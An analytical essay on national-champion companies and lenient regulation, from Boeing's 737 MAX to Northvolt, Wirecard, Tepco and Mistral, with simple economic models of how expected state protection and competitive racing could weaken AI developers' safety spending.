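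Defenders of the FAA can also point to Congress, which authorised delegation and set the agency's budget. In 2012 Congress told the FAA to work with industry on improving certification. But the law then in force allowed the agency to delegate but did not require it to, and the FAA chose to hand over 51 more tasks on the MAX. In October 2018, Congress told the agency to delegate fully the functions it had agreed to let a manufacturer perform, unless an inspection or investigation showed a need for limits. This was 19 months after the FAA had certified the MAX, so it cannot explain the original failure.

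Delegation and thin staffing therefore seem to explain most of the gaps in the FAA's knowledge, and industry pressure explains why it sometimes disregarded what it knew. Boeing's status as a national champion may have strengthened that pressure and made Congress less inclined to pay for a tougher regulator. The evidence that this status directly caused the FAA's failures is weaker. It would be more convincing if officials had argued that a strict decision would harm the country, as they often do about AI.

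### How far the comparison holds for AI developers

AI developers most resemble Boeing in that they know more about their products than the government does. They run most of the safety tests on their own models, and their staff face the same conflict as Boeing's representatives when a bad result would delay a release. A small government team can depend as heavily as the FAA did on what the company chooses to tell it. The outside evaluators whom Amodei proposed would be freer to object if the developer did not pay them or decide whom they could talk to.

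Competition from Airbus gave Boeing a reason to avoid anything that would delay the MAX, and AI developers put similar pressure on each other. An AI developer could also be tempted, as Boeing was, to describe a new capability as a small update if calling it new would mean more testing. This problem may be worse in AI because developers release models every few months, whereas the MAX took more than five years to develop and certify.

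The US government has more power to restrain Boeing than to restrain frontier AI developers. An airliner may not carry passengers without the FAA's approval, so the agency could stop the MAX with a single order. No US agency licenses frontier models, and the review Trump set up in June 2026 is voluntary. Boeing's case shows how a regulator with strong powers can fail to use them in time, but most of the restraint Boeing eventually faced depended on powers that do not exist for AI.

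Aviation also has a long record of accidents to measure new aircraft against. US airlines flew more than ten million flights a year between 2010 and 2018 and had one passenger death. By that standard, two crashes in a worldwide fleet of 387 aircraft clearly signaled a problem, and investigators could recover the flight data to find the cause. Nobody has a comparable record of how often AI models contribute to serious harm. If a model helps someone attack a power grid, investigators may struggle to show that the attack would have failed without it. An AI regulator that waited for the kind of proof the FAA wanted in March 2019 might wait much longer than the FAA did.

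Foreign governments would also have less power to correct an American mistake. China and the European countries could protect their passengers by closing their airspace to the MAX. They could ban an AI model from their markets too, but that would not stop someone elsewhere from using it to attack them. An order to the developer also could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

In one respect, an AI developer should be easier to restrain than Boeing. An airline that wants an alternative to the MAX may have to wait years for an Airbus, but many AI customers could switch to another model within days or months. However, the developer might be more fragile. During the grounding, Boeing had other aircraft to sell, a large defence business and assets to borrow against. A developer that had to withdraw its main models for 20 months would lose most of its revenue while still owing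 rent on its data centres. Officials would have to expect such a suspension to make the company fail, which could make them reluctant to order it.

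## National champions in Europe and Japan

France, Germany and Japan have backed particular companies more openly and for longer than the United States has. Airbus became the world's largest maker of airliners with state backing, but Northvolt, a Swedish battery company that German taxpayers helped to finance, went bankrupt in March 2025. Regulators were also lenient with two prominent companies, the German payments firm Wirecard and the Japanese electricity company Tepco, with disastrous results.

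### The case for champions and the soft budget constraint

The simplest argument for a champion is scale. If an airliner costs $15 billion to develop, the maker must recover $150 million per aircraft if it sells 100, but only $15 million if it sells 1,000. A continent may have room for only one such company, and private investors may not be willing to wait until it is large enough to make a profit.

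Companies in a young industry also learn from each other's mistakes, so the ones that make the mistakes rarely get the full benefit. *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, 2024), a review of the research, describes the first mechanised cotton mills in France, many of which got the layout of the factory floor wrong. Later mills used the layouts that worked without paying for the experiments. A subsidy can therefore be worthwhile even if the first companies to receive it do badly.

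Governments also worry about security of supply. A manufacturer that buys cheap foreign chips does not account for the danger to the whole country if the foreign government stops exporting them. Some investments are also profitable only if others go ahead. A battery factory and a local supplier of materials, for instance, may each need the other. Juhász and colleagues point out that a government can persuade both companies to build by offering a guarantee, which costs it nothing if both then make money.

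Only scale is a strong argument for a single champion. Learning and security are reasons to help an industry, but not necessarily one company. Three battery makers would run more experiments than one, and if one failed, the country would still have two.

The main danger is what the Hungarian economist János Kornai called the soft budget constraint. A company's budget constraint is hard if it must close when it cannot cover its costs, and soft if it can expect someone else, usually the state, to make up the difference. Kornai developed the idea in the 1970s while studying Hungary's state-owned companies, which hardly ever closed, however much they lost. The state helped them with subsidies, tax relief, easy credit or permission to raise prices, so their managers worried less about costs than about their relations with the ministries.

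Suppose a company could spend €10 million on reorganising a factory and cut its losses by €50 million. If it bears its own losses, it comes out €40 million ahead. If the state covers 90 percent of them, the company would save only €5 million, so it leaves the factory as it is and the public pays an extra €45 million. This form of moral hazard doesn't require a crisis, since the company can lose a little too much every year.

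The commitment problem makes it hard for a government to stop paying. Suppose a government has already put €1 billion into a factory that will be worth €400 million if the government spends another €300 million, and nothing otherwise. Finishing the factory is now the better choice, although nobody would have spent €1.3 billion on it at the start. Managers who expect the government to keep paying have less reason to control how they spend the first billion.

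### What six projects cost and achieved

| Project | Public money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus, from 1970 | About $15 billion in development loans by 2006, on US figures | World's largest airliner maker |
| Plan Calcul, France, 1966–75 | Several hundred million francs at first, and billions later for the merged company | No independent French computer maker |
| Chip research consortium, Japan, 1976–80 | About ¥30 billion of a ¥70 billion budget | Japanese companies led the world in memory chips in the 1980s |
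| Fifth Generation computers, Japan, 1982–92 | About ¥54 billion | Working prototypes but few commercial products |
| Elpida, Japan, 2009–12 | ¥30 billion of share capital | Bankruptcy and sale to a US company |
| Northvolt, 2023–25 | €600 million from Germany, besides other public support | Bankruptcy, with part of the German money recovered |

The European governments behind Airbus lent it much of the cost of developing each aircraft, and it repaid them out of sales. This shared the risk without protecting Airbus from competition, because airlines could always buy from Boeing. The A320 sold well, but the giant A380 did not. When Airbus announced in 2019 that it would stop making the A380, it had repaid only about a third of Germany's €942 million loan for the aircraft.

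Economists have also suggested that such aid can shift profits from foreign companies to domestic ones, a possibility that *Industrial Policy in Japan* discusses. Suppose a new type of airliner would earn a single maker $10 billion, but two makers would each lose $1 billion. If Europe promises Airbus $2 billion to build it, Airbus makes money whatever Boeing does, so Boeing should stay out and Europe gains $10 billion in profit. In practice Boeing kept competing, and the United States challenged Europe's loans to Airbus at the World Trade Organization, which in 2019 allowed US tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year.

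France launched the Plan Calcul in response to a real supply problem. In the mid-1960s the American company General Electric took control of Machines Bull, the leading French computer maker, and the US government blocked exports of powerful computers that France wanted for its nuclear weapons programme. President de Gaulle's government merged several smaller firms into a new champion, CII, and directed public orders to it. CII sold little abroad. In 1975 France gave up on an alliance with Siemens of Germany and Philips of the Netherlands, and merged CII with a company partly owned by the American manufacturer Honeywell.

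The merged company, later renamed Bull, shows how long a soft budget constraint can last. France nationalised it in 1982, put in about 11 billion francs of capital in the 1990s, and lent it €450 million in the early 2000s. In 2025 the state agreed to buy the supercomputer business descended from Bull for up to €410 million. France still wanted its own machines for simulating nuclear weapons, and the need that had justified the first subsidy continued to give the government a reason to pay.

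Japan's chip consortium had a narrower aim. Five competing electronics companies worked together on ways to make the next generation of memory chips, and then each sold its own chips. The companies paid more than half the cost. The government-funded Fifth Generation project tried to build computers that would reason by applying logical rules to many parts of a problem at once, which was much less certain to work. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that few customers wanted the specialised machines. The ministry ended the project after ten years, as planned. A research project is easier to end than a company, which has creditors and a large workforce.

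Shimamoto (2021) found similarly mixed results in aircraft, petrochemicals and mainframe computers. The Japanese government usually wanted fewer companies producing on a larger scale, but companies reinterpreted its policies as far as the official limits allowed. Japan's record is therefore weaker evidence about planning by officials than its reputation suggests.

Elpida combined the memory-chip businesses of NEC and Hitachi, which were losing ground to the South Korean company Samsung. In 2009 a state development bank bought ¥30 billion of its shares, and the government guaranteed most of that investment against loss. Chip prices then fell again, and the strong yen hurt exports. This time the government let Elpida fail, and it filed for bankruptcy in February 2012 with debts of about ¥448 billion. The American company Micron bought it the following year and kept its Hiroshima factory running,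 so production continued in Japan under foreign ownership. The Japanese government has since subsidised Micron to expand there.

### Germany's loan to Northvolt

In October 2023 the German development bank KfW lent Northvolt €600 million through a convertible bond, which the lender can exchange for shares. The money was for a battery factory with about 3,000 jobs near Heide, in the northern state of Schleswig-Holstein. The federal government and the state government each guaranteed half of the loan.

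*Northvolt-Wandelanleihe* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), the German government's reply to questions from the opposition party AfD, explains how the government had judged the risk. It says that the consultancy PwC simulated Northvolt's future value 20,000 times, and that the company failed to repay in full in only 14 percent of the simulations. That implies an average loss of at most €84 million (14 percent of €600 million). PwC also found that Northvolt could not repay the loan from its own operations by 2028 and would have to borrow again from someone else.

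Northvolt's bankruptcy alone does not prove PwC's 14 percent risk estimate wrong. But PwC started from Northvolt's own plan, which assumed the company would become one of the world's ten largest battery makers within three or four years. It then used a group of listed companies to estimate how much the value might vary. According to press reports cited by the AfD, federal auditors objected that those companies were much more mature than Northvolt, and that the economics ministry had acted largely on hope.

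PwC had called the risk "acceptable", so officials did not seek a second assessment. The finance ministry dealt mainly with the budget procedures, and parliament's budget committee also heard that the risk was acceptable. The government considered the loan justified because Germany and Europe had a strategic interest in making their own batteries. They did have that interest, but it did not make Northvolt more likely to repay the loan.

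The government also took comfort from more than 30 private investors, including Goldman Sachs, that had invested on the same terms. According to the trade publication Evertiq, Goldman later said its stake was a minority investment held through highly diversified funds that limit how much they put into one company. Such funds can make a bad investment without having misjudged the risk, because they expect other investments to pay off, whereas Germany had put €600 million into one factory.

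Northvolt fell behind on deliveries, and BMW cancelled an order worth about $2 billion in June 2024. When Northvolt filed for bankruptcy protection in the United States that November, it had about $5.8 billion of debt and $30 million in cash, barely enough for a week. The Swedish government had already refused to buy shares in it. Bloomberg's *Germany Takes On €600 Million in Northvolt Debt After Insolvency* (2024) reports that the German government then reimbursed KfW for its loan to Northvolt. The German government blames unforeseeable events, such as a crisis at one of Northvolt's main customers, but it knew about the production problems before it lent the money.

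KfW protected some of the money by requiring Northvolt to pass all of it to its German subsidiary, which did not go bankrupt with its parent. By April 2026 the subsidiary had repaid €153 million and expected to return up to €69 million more, while about €330 million had gone into buildings, land and machines (dpa-AFX, *Bund sichert 153 Millionen Euro aus Northvolt-Insolvenz*). The American battery company Lyten then reportedly agreed to pay about €60 million for the site (Tageblatt, *Lyten übernimmt Northvolt-Gelände wohl für 60 Millionen Euro*, 2026). Even if the public received the full €69 million and the entire sale price, it would still have lost almost €320 million.

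Europe's governments treated Northvolt as a champion but did not rescue it. The loan to Northvolt shows that officials can accept too much risk because a project is strategic and still refuse to keep funding it once it has clearly failed.

### Why famous cases mislead

Supporters of industrial policy tend to cite Airbus, and opponents cite failures like Northvolt. Neither example shows how the average subsidy performs. Suppose a government makes ten loans of $100 million, nine borrowers repay nothing, and the tenth loan brings in $2 billion. The policy has doubled the government's money, but a critic can point to nine failures. A success can mislead too, because the company might have done just as well without help.

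Juhász and colleagues cite the US Energy Department's loan guarantees for Solyndra, a solar company that failed, and Tesla, which survived and became enormous. They argue that a government does not need to pick winners consistently if it can "let losers go". That requires targets set in advance, close monitoring and a procedure for ending support. Even this programme, which had a major success in Tesla, kept backing Solyndra long after it was clear that the company would not become viable.

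In *Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan (1955-1990)*, Beason and Weinstein (1993) compared several kinds of government support across Japanese industries. They found that a disproportionate share went to slow-growing industries and to those where producing more did not lower costs, and found no evidence that support raised productivity. This contradicts the popular view that Japanese officials moved money into the industries of the future.

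Slow growth in industries that received government support does not show that the support was useless, because they might have grown even more slowly without it. Governments often help an industry because it is in trouble, as Japan did with textiles. Korenaga, in *Are Picked up Losers Really Losers*, agrees that most of the targets were slow-growing or declining, but notes that researchers disagree about whether particular measures worked.

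In a simple model by Juhász and colleagues, an industry's growth is (1 − θ(1 − s))A, minus the cost of the subsidy. A is how fast the industry could grow if nothing held it back, θ is the share of that growth it loses to a market failure, and s is the share of the failure that the subsidy corrects. If A is 5 percent a year and a subsidy of size s costs 2.5s² percentage points of growth, the best subsidy equals θ.

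| Government | Industry | θ | Subsidy (s) | Growth without subsidy | Growth with subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to correct market failures | Minor problem | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| Tries to correct market failures | Serious problem | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Favours its allies | No political connections | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| Favours its allies | Well connected | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4.0% | 3.2% |

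Suppose that under two different governments, the industry with the larger subsidy grows more slowly. The first government's subsidies helped both of its industries, while the second government's subsidies harmed the industry it favoured. A researcher who sees only the subsidies and the growth that followed can't distinguish these cases, so the pattern that Beason and Weinstein found fits either explanation.

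### Zombie companies and competitive subsidies

Japan's experience after its property and share prices collapsed in the early 1990s is better evidence of the soft budget constraint. *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan* (Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap, 2008) found that large banks kept lending to insolvent companies, or "zombies". A bank might lend a company ¥1 billion to pay the interest on the ¥20 billion it already owed. The old loan then looked sound, so the bank did not have to report a loss that would have reduced its capital.

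Japanese regulators let banks keep lending to troubled borrowers. According to Caballero and colleagues, most large banks met capital standards only because inspections were lax. In 1997 Japan's finance ministry still insisted that the banks would need no public money, at least five years after the bad loans came to light. Chicago Booth's *Zombie Lending in Japan* describes the banks as gambling that their borrowers would recover or that the government would bail the banks out. Leniency towards the banks was therefore in effect a covert bailout of their borrowers.

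The three economists identified zombies by looking for companies that paid less interest than even the safest borrowers would have owed on the same debts. If the lowest normal rate was 2 percent, for example, a company paying ¥120 million a year on ¥10 billion of debt was receiving a hidden subsidy of at least ¥80 million. Compared with industries that had few zombies, those with many had lower productivity, fewer new jobs, and less investment by healthy companies, because the zombies kept workers and customers who would otherwise have moved to the healthy companies.

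Some of these companies may have deserved the loans. In *Lending to Unhealthy Firms*, Peek and Chakraborty distinguish companies that were short of money from companies that were bad at their business, and argue that lending to the first group could be useful. The Japanese evidence suggests that lenders who want to avoid reporting a loss are bad at telling the two apart.

Subsidies do less harm when companies still have to compete. In *Industrial Policy and Competition*, Aghion, Cai and colleagues (2015) studied medium and large enterprises in China between 1998 and 2007. They measured competition with the Lerner index, the gap between price and marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) as a share of the price. A lower figure means stronger competition. Government support raised productivity growth more in competitive industries, and when officials spread it across companies or favoured younger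 and more productive ones.

The type of help mattered too. In Juhász and colleagues' summary of the results, subsidies and tax holidays raised productivity in competitive industries, but loans and tariffs did not. In an earlier version of the study, Dewatripont, Aghion and colleagues concluded that aid works better when it goes to more than a few companies. This is evidence against choosing a single champion, though not against supporting an industry. Applied to AI, it would favour a tax credit open to every developer over a loan guarantee for one.

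According to Juhász and colleagues, newer studies are more favourable to industrial policy than older ones. South Korea's drive to build heavy industry in the 1970s raised output and productivity in the industries it targeted, and the gains persisted. In Britain, investment subsidies for poor regions created jobs, but only at small firms, and did not raise productivity. Juhász and colleagues consider South Korea's programme exceptionally effective, so other governments should not expect the same result. Most of these studies measure support for industries or regions, and do not show whether one protected company would have done better than several.

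### Wirecard and its German regulator

Wirecard was an electronic payments company based near Munich. In September 2018 it replaced Commerzbank, one of Germany's largest banks, in the DAX, the index of the country's leading shares. Germany has few large technology companies, and many politicians and investors were proud of this one. In January 2019 the Financial Times began reporting that staff in Singapore had falsified accounts.

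BaFin, the financial regulator, responded by acting against Wirecard's critics. In February 2019 it banned investors from taking new short positions in Wirecard (bets that its share price would fall) for two months. BaFin had never imposed such a ban for a single company before, and one reason it gave was Wirecard's importance to the economy. In April it filed a criminal complaint against short sellers and two Financial Times journalists, alleging market manipulation. Many investors took the ban as a sign that the accusations were false.

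The accusations were largely true. In June 2020 Wirecard's auditor could not confirm that €1.9 billion of the company's cash existed, and the company filed for insolvency a week later. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists that September, and the head of BaFin lost his job the following January.

BaFin had other reasons for its mistake besides national pride. Munich prosecutors had passed on a claim from Wirecard's side that journalists were trying to extort money from the company. BaFin also treated Wirecard mainly as a technology company, so it directly supervised only the group's bank, and a private body with few staff was responsible for checking the group's accounts. The European markets regulator reviewed the case, criticised BaFin's handling of it and warned that BaFin's close contact with the finance ministry could expose it to political influence. These explanations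 are hard to separate, but BaFin did give the company's importance as a reason at the time. That is more direct evidence of champion status affecting a regulator than anything in the Boeing case.

Despite this protection, Germany let Wirecard fail. The company's shares became almost worthless, and a subsidiary of KfW lost about €90 million it had lent Wirecard.

### Tepco and the Fukushima inquiry

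Tepco supplied electricity to Tokyo and the surrounding region and owned the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the plant's power, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission, which reported in July 2012 that the disaster was "manmade" and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and Tepco.

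The commission found that Tepco and the nuclear safety agency had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to flood the site could cut off all its power. The agency also knew that Tepco had done nothing about this, but did not order the company to act. In the early 1990s another official body had considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of power. It decided not to require this, and asked the electricity companies to write the justification. The commission had to use its legal powers to obtain the documents that showed this.

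The safety agency belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. Japan imports nearly all its oil and gas, so officials saw nuclear power as essential to the country's security. The commission called the result regulatory capture. Officials were protecting the whole nuclear industry more than Tepco in particular, and they treated other electricity companies similarly. Lax regulation did not make an accident inevitable. The Onagawa plant had the same regulator and was closer to the epicentre, but it survived because its owner had built it on higher ground.

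Tepco was also rescued financially. In July 2012 the state put in ¥1 trillion and took majority control, and a public fund advanced the money to compensate victims. Because Tepco avoided bankruptcy, its lenders got their money back and its shareholders kept diluted shares. By the end of 2023 the government put the total cost of compensation and clean-up at ¥23.4 trillion, far more than Tepco could have paid alone. Japan also moved nuclear regulation to a new authority outside the economy ministry, and nearly all the country's reactors stayed shut for years awaiting its approval.

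Tepco is a closer comparison than a bank for the worst that could happen with an AI developer. The Japanese state failed to restrain a company it considered essential, the Fukushima accident caused enormous harm, and the state still could not let the company stop operating because it supplied Tokyo's electricity. An AI developer would probably be easier to replace than Tepco.

### The veto of Siemens–Alstom

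European governments do not always get the national champions they want. In 2017 Siemens and its French rival Alstom agreed to merge their railway businesses. The French and German governments strongly supported the merger, arguing that Europe needed a company large enough to compete with CRRC, the Chinese state-owned group that makes more trains than anyone else.

The European Commission, which enforces competition law across the EU, blocked the merger in February 2019. It found that the merger would reduce competition in signalling systems and very fast trains, raising prices for railways and passengers. It saw no prospect of CRRC selling those products in Europe in the near future. The French and German ministers then proposed giving national governments a way to override such decisions, but the EU did not adopt the idea.

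The Commission could refuse because it did not answer to either government, and the law required it to consider competition rather than national prestige. BaFin, by contrast, reported to the finance ministry of Germany, where Wirecard was a source of national pride. Japan's safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Independence does not guarantee a correct decision, and the Commission might have underestimated China. Still, Alstom grew without the merger by buying the train business of the Canadian company Bombardier in 2021, after agreeing to sell some factories and products.

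### France's defence of Mistral

Mistral, a French developer of general-purpose AI models, was seven months old when it became an issue in EU lawmaking. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for such models in the EU's AI Act and proposed that companies write their own codes of conduct instead. Germany also had its own developer to consider, Aleph Alpha. President Macron warned that Europe might regulate these technologies and then no longer produce them.

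France had itself proposed duties for general-purpose AI in May 2022, when it chaired the negotiations between member states and Mistral did not yet exist. Mistral may not be the only reason France changed its position, because ChatGPT's release had since led many governments to see AI as more important. But the company had good access to the government. Cédric O, who had been France's digital minister until 2022, owned shares in Mistral and spoke out against the draft rules while serving on a government committee on AI.

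France got only part of what it wanted. The final law kept binding duties for general-purpose models, with lighter duties for most open models and heavier ones for the most powerful models. In February 2024, weeks after member states approved the text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Some members of the European Parliament complained that Mistral, which they had heard described as Europe's alternative to American AI, was now helping an American company.

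Government support has grown since then. Bpifrance, the state investment bank, has held shares in Mistral since 2023, as the US government now holds shares in Intel. In February 2025 Macron urged people to use Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced an agreement that lets the military use Mistral's models on French computers. In March Bpifrance was among the banks that lent the company $830 million for a data centre near Paris.

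Mistral also has private backers with money to lose. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML invested €1.3 billion in a September 2025 funding round that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion, a small fraction of OpenAI's value. Mistral has to compete with much larger American developers for customers outside government, which should encourage it to control its costs. However, if it ran into trouble, the French state could lose money as a shareholder and a lender, and its army could lose a supplier. That would give the government several reasons to help, like the investors with multiple claims that worried the IMF.

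The French government has less say over how strictly Mistral must follow the AI Act. The European Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models, so a French minister who wanted leniency for Mistral would have to persuade the institution that blocked the Siemens-Alstom merger.

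## How expected state protection could change safety decisions

State protection makes AI more dangerous only if developers expect it and take less care as a result. A simple model can show how large that effect might be and which decisions it would change. Competition between developers can change the same decisions, so the effects of expected protection and competition are hard to tell apart in practice.

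### A developer's choice of safety measures

Suppose a developer spends c a year on safety and has a chance p(c) of causing a disaster that year, which falls as c rises. The disaster would do harm H. The developer can pay at most its assets, A, so it loses either H or A, whichever is smaller. If it expects the state to absorb a share g of that loss, it will choose c to minimise

c + p(c)(1 − g) min(H, A)

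For society as a whole, the cost to minimise is c + p(c)H, because someone has to bear all of the harm.

Suppose H is $500 billion, A is $100 billion, and a safety measure costs $0.8 billion a year and cuts the yearly risk by one percentage point. Society gains 1 percent of $500 billion, or $5 billion. The developer gains 1 percent of $100 billion, or $1 billion, which is more than the measure costs, so it adopts the measure. If the developer expects the state to absorb half its loss (g = 0.5), it gains only $0.5 billion, which is less than the cost, so it doesn't adopt the measure.

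The measure is worth $4.5 billion more to society than to the protected developer. Limited assets account for $4 billion of that gap and protection for only $0.5 billion, but protection changes the developer's decision once g exceeds 0.2, because the measure then saves the developer less than its $0.8 billion cost. If the same measure cost $0.3 billion, the developer would still gain by buying it at g = 0.5, while at $2 billion it would not be worth buying even without protection. Expected protection therefore matters for measures that the developer would otherwise be only just willing to pay for.

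A developer also has to decide how much to spend on safety in total. Suppose the yearly risk is 4 percent with no safety spending, and each additional $0.7 billion or so halves it.

| Who decides | Loss that counts | Best yearly spending | Remaining yearly risk | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $500 billion | $3.0 billion | 0.2% | $1 billion |
| Developer without protection | $100 billion | $1.4 billion | 1% | $5 billion |
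| Developer with g = 0.5 | $50 billion | $0.7 billion | 2% | $10 billion |

The protected developer stops reducing the risk at 2 percent. Cutting it to 1 percent would cost another $0.7 billion but be worth only $0.5 billion to the developer. In this version, protection adds $5 billion a year to the expected harm, slightly more than limited assets do, because the developer forgoes cheaper measures that would have reduced the risk most.

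In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts how likely AI's dangerous capabilities were to cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, in the five years to late 2030 if nobody took extra precautions. The average estimate was 21.5 percent, or about 4.7 percent a year if spread evenly. That covers every developer and user in the world, so 4 percent would be high for one company. The estimates are also beliefs rather than measured frequencies. The experts held developers and governments most responsible for preventing harm, but thought users and the public were most exposed to it. In the model, too, the developer chooses the risk and other people bear most of the loss.

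### Harm larger than a company can pay for

A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay for all the harm it might cause, so liability beyond what it can pay does not deter it. Trout tested whether AI developers could pay $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers might cover for one company. Based on 2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay that amount. Several start-ups could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have had to ask investors for the money. Trout had treated judgment-proofness as the industry's main problem in earlier work, but to his surprise he concluded that it was not.

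Investors have since valued OpenAI at $852 billion, up from the $300 billion that Trout cited. The higher valuation supports his conclusion for a loss of $20 billion, but a $500 billion disaster would be 25 times as large, and a valuation is not cash. After a disaster, investors might refuse to put in more money, and researchers could leave for rivals because California does not enforce noncompete agreements. In the model, A is therefore the company's value after the accident, which could be far lower than before.

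Limited assets can also encourage care slightly, because if a disaster bankrupts a developer, the money it spent on safety would otherwise have gone to the victims. For a developer that spends $0.8 billion on safety and faces a 2 percent risk of such a disaster, this lowers the expected cost of the spending by $16 million, too little to affect the decision. The main effect, that companies take less care when they could not pay for the damage, is much better documented. Trout cites strong evidence of it from environmental law.

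The hope of a government rescue would give managers no extra reason to risk a disaster that kills everyone. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that nobody could hold a developer accountable afterwards and that governments could not pay for the loss. Since the managers would die too, their caution would depend mainly on whether they believed in the danger.

### Charity hazard and the fear of a crackdown

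Charity hazard can arise even if nobody bails out the company. In Trout's account, disaster relief is a hidden subsidy, because the public pays for rescue work, clean-up and compensation that the company would otherwise have to pay for.

Government relief for victims weakens a developer's incentive to take care mainly for accidents the company could survive. Suppose a developer with $100 billion causes an accident that does $60 billion of harm. If the government pays the victims $30 billion and never recovers it, the developer's loss falls by half, as it would at g = 0.5. But if the harm is $500 billion and the government pays $300 billion, victims can still claim $200 billion, so the developer loses everything with or without the relief. In disasters that large, only help for the company or its owners would change its incentive.

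Regulatory forbearance also matters mainly for accidents a company can survive. If a developer thinks there is only an even chance that regulators will make it pay a $10 billion penalty, its expected penalty is $5 billion. Expecting forbearance can affect ordinary decisions every year, whereas a rescue matters only if the company fails.

The evidence on charity hazard is mixed. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the responsible companies relied on the government's emergency services and funds, but Trout's brief review found that this charity was quite limited because the government later recovered much of what it spent. Trout also cites evidence that US insurers became less careful when the government agreed to cover part of their losses from terrorism without adjusting its fees to the risk. By contrast, people who buy more insurance against natural disasters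 also tend to take more precautions, apparently because they worry more.

Expected punishment can offset expected help. The protected developer in the first example stands to lose $50 billion, but it will buy the safety measure only if it stands to lose at least $80 billion. A regulatory crackdown that cost its owners another $30 billion would therefore restore the incentive. Japan combined bailout and backlash after Fukushima, rescuing Tepco while nearly all the country's reactors stayed shut, although Trout considers the two mutually exclusive to some extent.

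A crackdown on every developer is a weaker deterrent than it seems. Suppose one developer's accident leads to rules that cost each of five developers $30 billion. The industry loses $150 billion, but the developer that caused the accident considers only its own $30 billion. Each company wants the others to be careful but can save money by being less careful itself. US nuclear operators had the same problem, and set up a joint body to inspect one another's plants only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

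Trout works for an AI insurer, which he says did not fund the research. His claim that expected backlash reduces the hazard also goes against the company's commercial interest.

### Racing against rivals

A developer with no hope of state help might still neglect safety because it fears losing to a competitor. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

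Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is how much a team minds losing, so if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Skill matters more than cutting corners when μ is high.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team cuts safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But the cut also adds ε to the chance that the team's own victory ends in disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), and teams choose full safety if that figure is above 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams would each choose s = 0.5, and five teams would each choose s = 0.2.

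| Teams | How much they mind losing (e) | Disaster risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Disaster risk if everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

These percentages come from the model's equations with μ = 1 and are not forecasts. More teams and fiercer rivalry raise the risk. So does knowing the other teams' capabilities, because a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut safety to stay in front. Developers who publish their models' test scores are closer to the case in the last column.

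The model doesn't include a government, but we can add one by assuming that the state saves part of a winning company that causes a disaster, so the team keeps a tenth of the value of success. With two teams, e = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, each team then chooses a safety level s of about 0.39, and the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 61 percent. Expected protection raises the risk because it makes a team's own disaster less damaging to it and winning more attractive.

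OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell competing AI systems, so coming second has hurt them less than it does in the model when e is 1. But Trout argues that what their leaders believe is what matters, and several have described the race to build human-level AI as decisive for humanity. He cites press reports that developers rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after releasing a model. He also cites a survey of machine-learning researchers in which about 70 percent wanted safety research to have higher priority.

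Competition encourages some safety work. Customers avoid a model that often invents facts, so a developer gains sales by fixing that fault. But customers rarely notice whether a developer has prevented a once-in-fifty-years catastrophe. Trout therefore expects competing developers to neglect rare disasters in particular, and these are also the disasters most likely to bring government help.

### When owners have more to lose

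Owners who expect large future profits have a reason to protect their company even if the government would cover some of its losses. Economists call these expected profits the company's franchise value, or charter value for a bank. The US government insured bank deposits for a fixed fee, however risky the bank, which gave banks a reason to gamble. Yet the system seemed to work well for about 50 years, and Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used charter value to explain why serious problems appeared only in the early 1980s.

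Keeley's explanation was that stronger competition had made bank charters less valuable, so owners had less to lose and took riskier assets and held less capital. He tested this on a sample of 85 large banking companies between 1970 and 1986 in the working paper *Deposit insurance, risk, and market power in banking*, and found that risk rose as charter values fell. Deposit insurance existed before charters lost value, but it did serious damage only when owners had less to protect.

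Suppose the developer in the first example has $100 billion of assets and expects future profits worth $200 billion today, all of which its owners would lose if it failed. The safety measure is now worth $3 billion to them, or $1.5 billion if they expect the state to save half of the combined value. They buy it in both cases. If competition then eliminates the expected profits, the figures fall back to $1 billion and $0.5 billion, and the owners again buy the measure only if they don't expect state protection.

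*Competition and Risk Taking in Banking* presents a model that challenges part of Keeley's argument. When competition reduces a bank's profit margins, the bank is closer to failure and may respond by making safer loans. But competition still makes banks less stable in this model, because the harm from thinner margins outweighs the benefit of the extra caution. Strong competition can also give banks less reason to build up capital.

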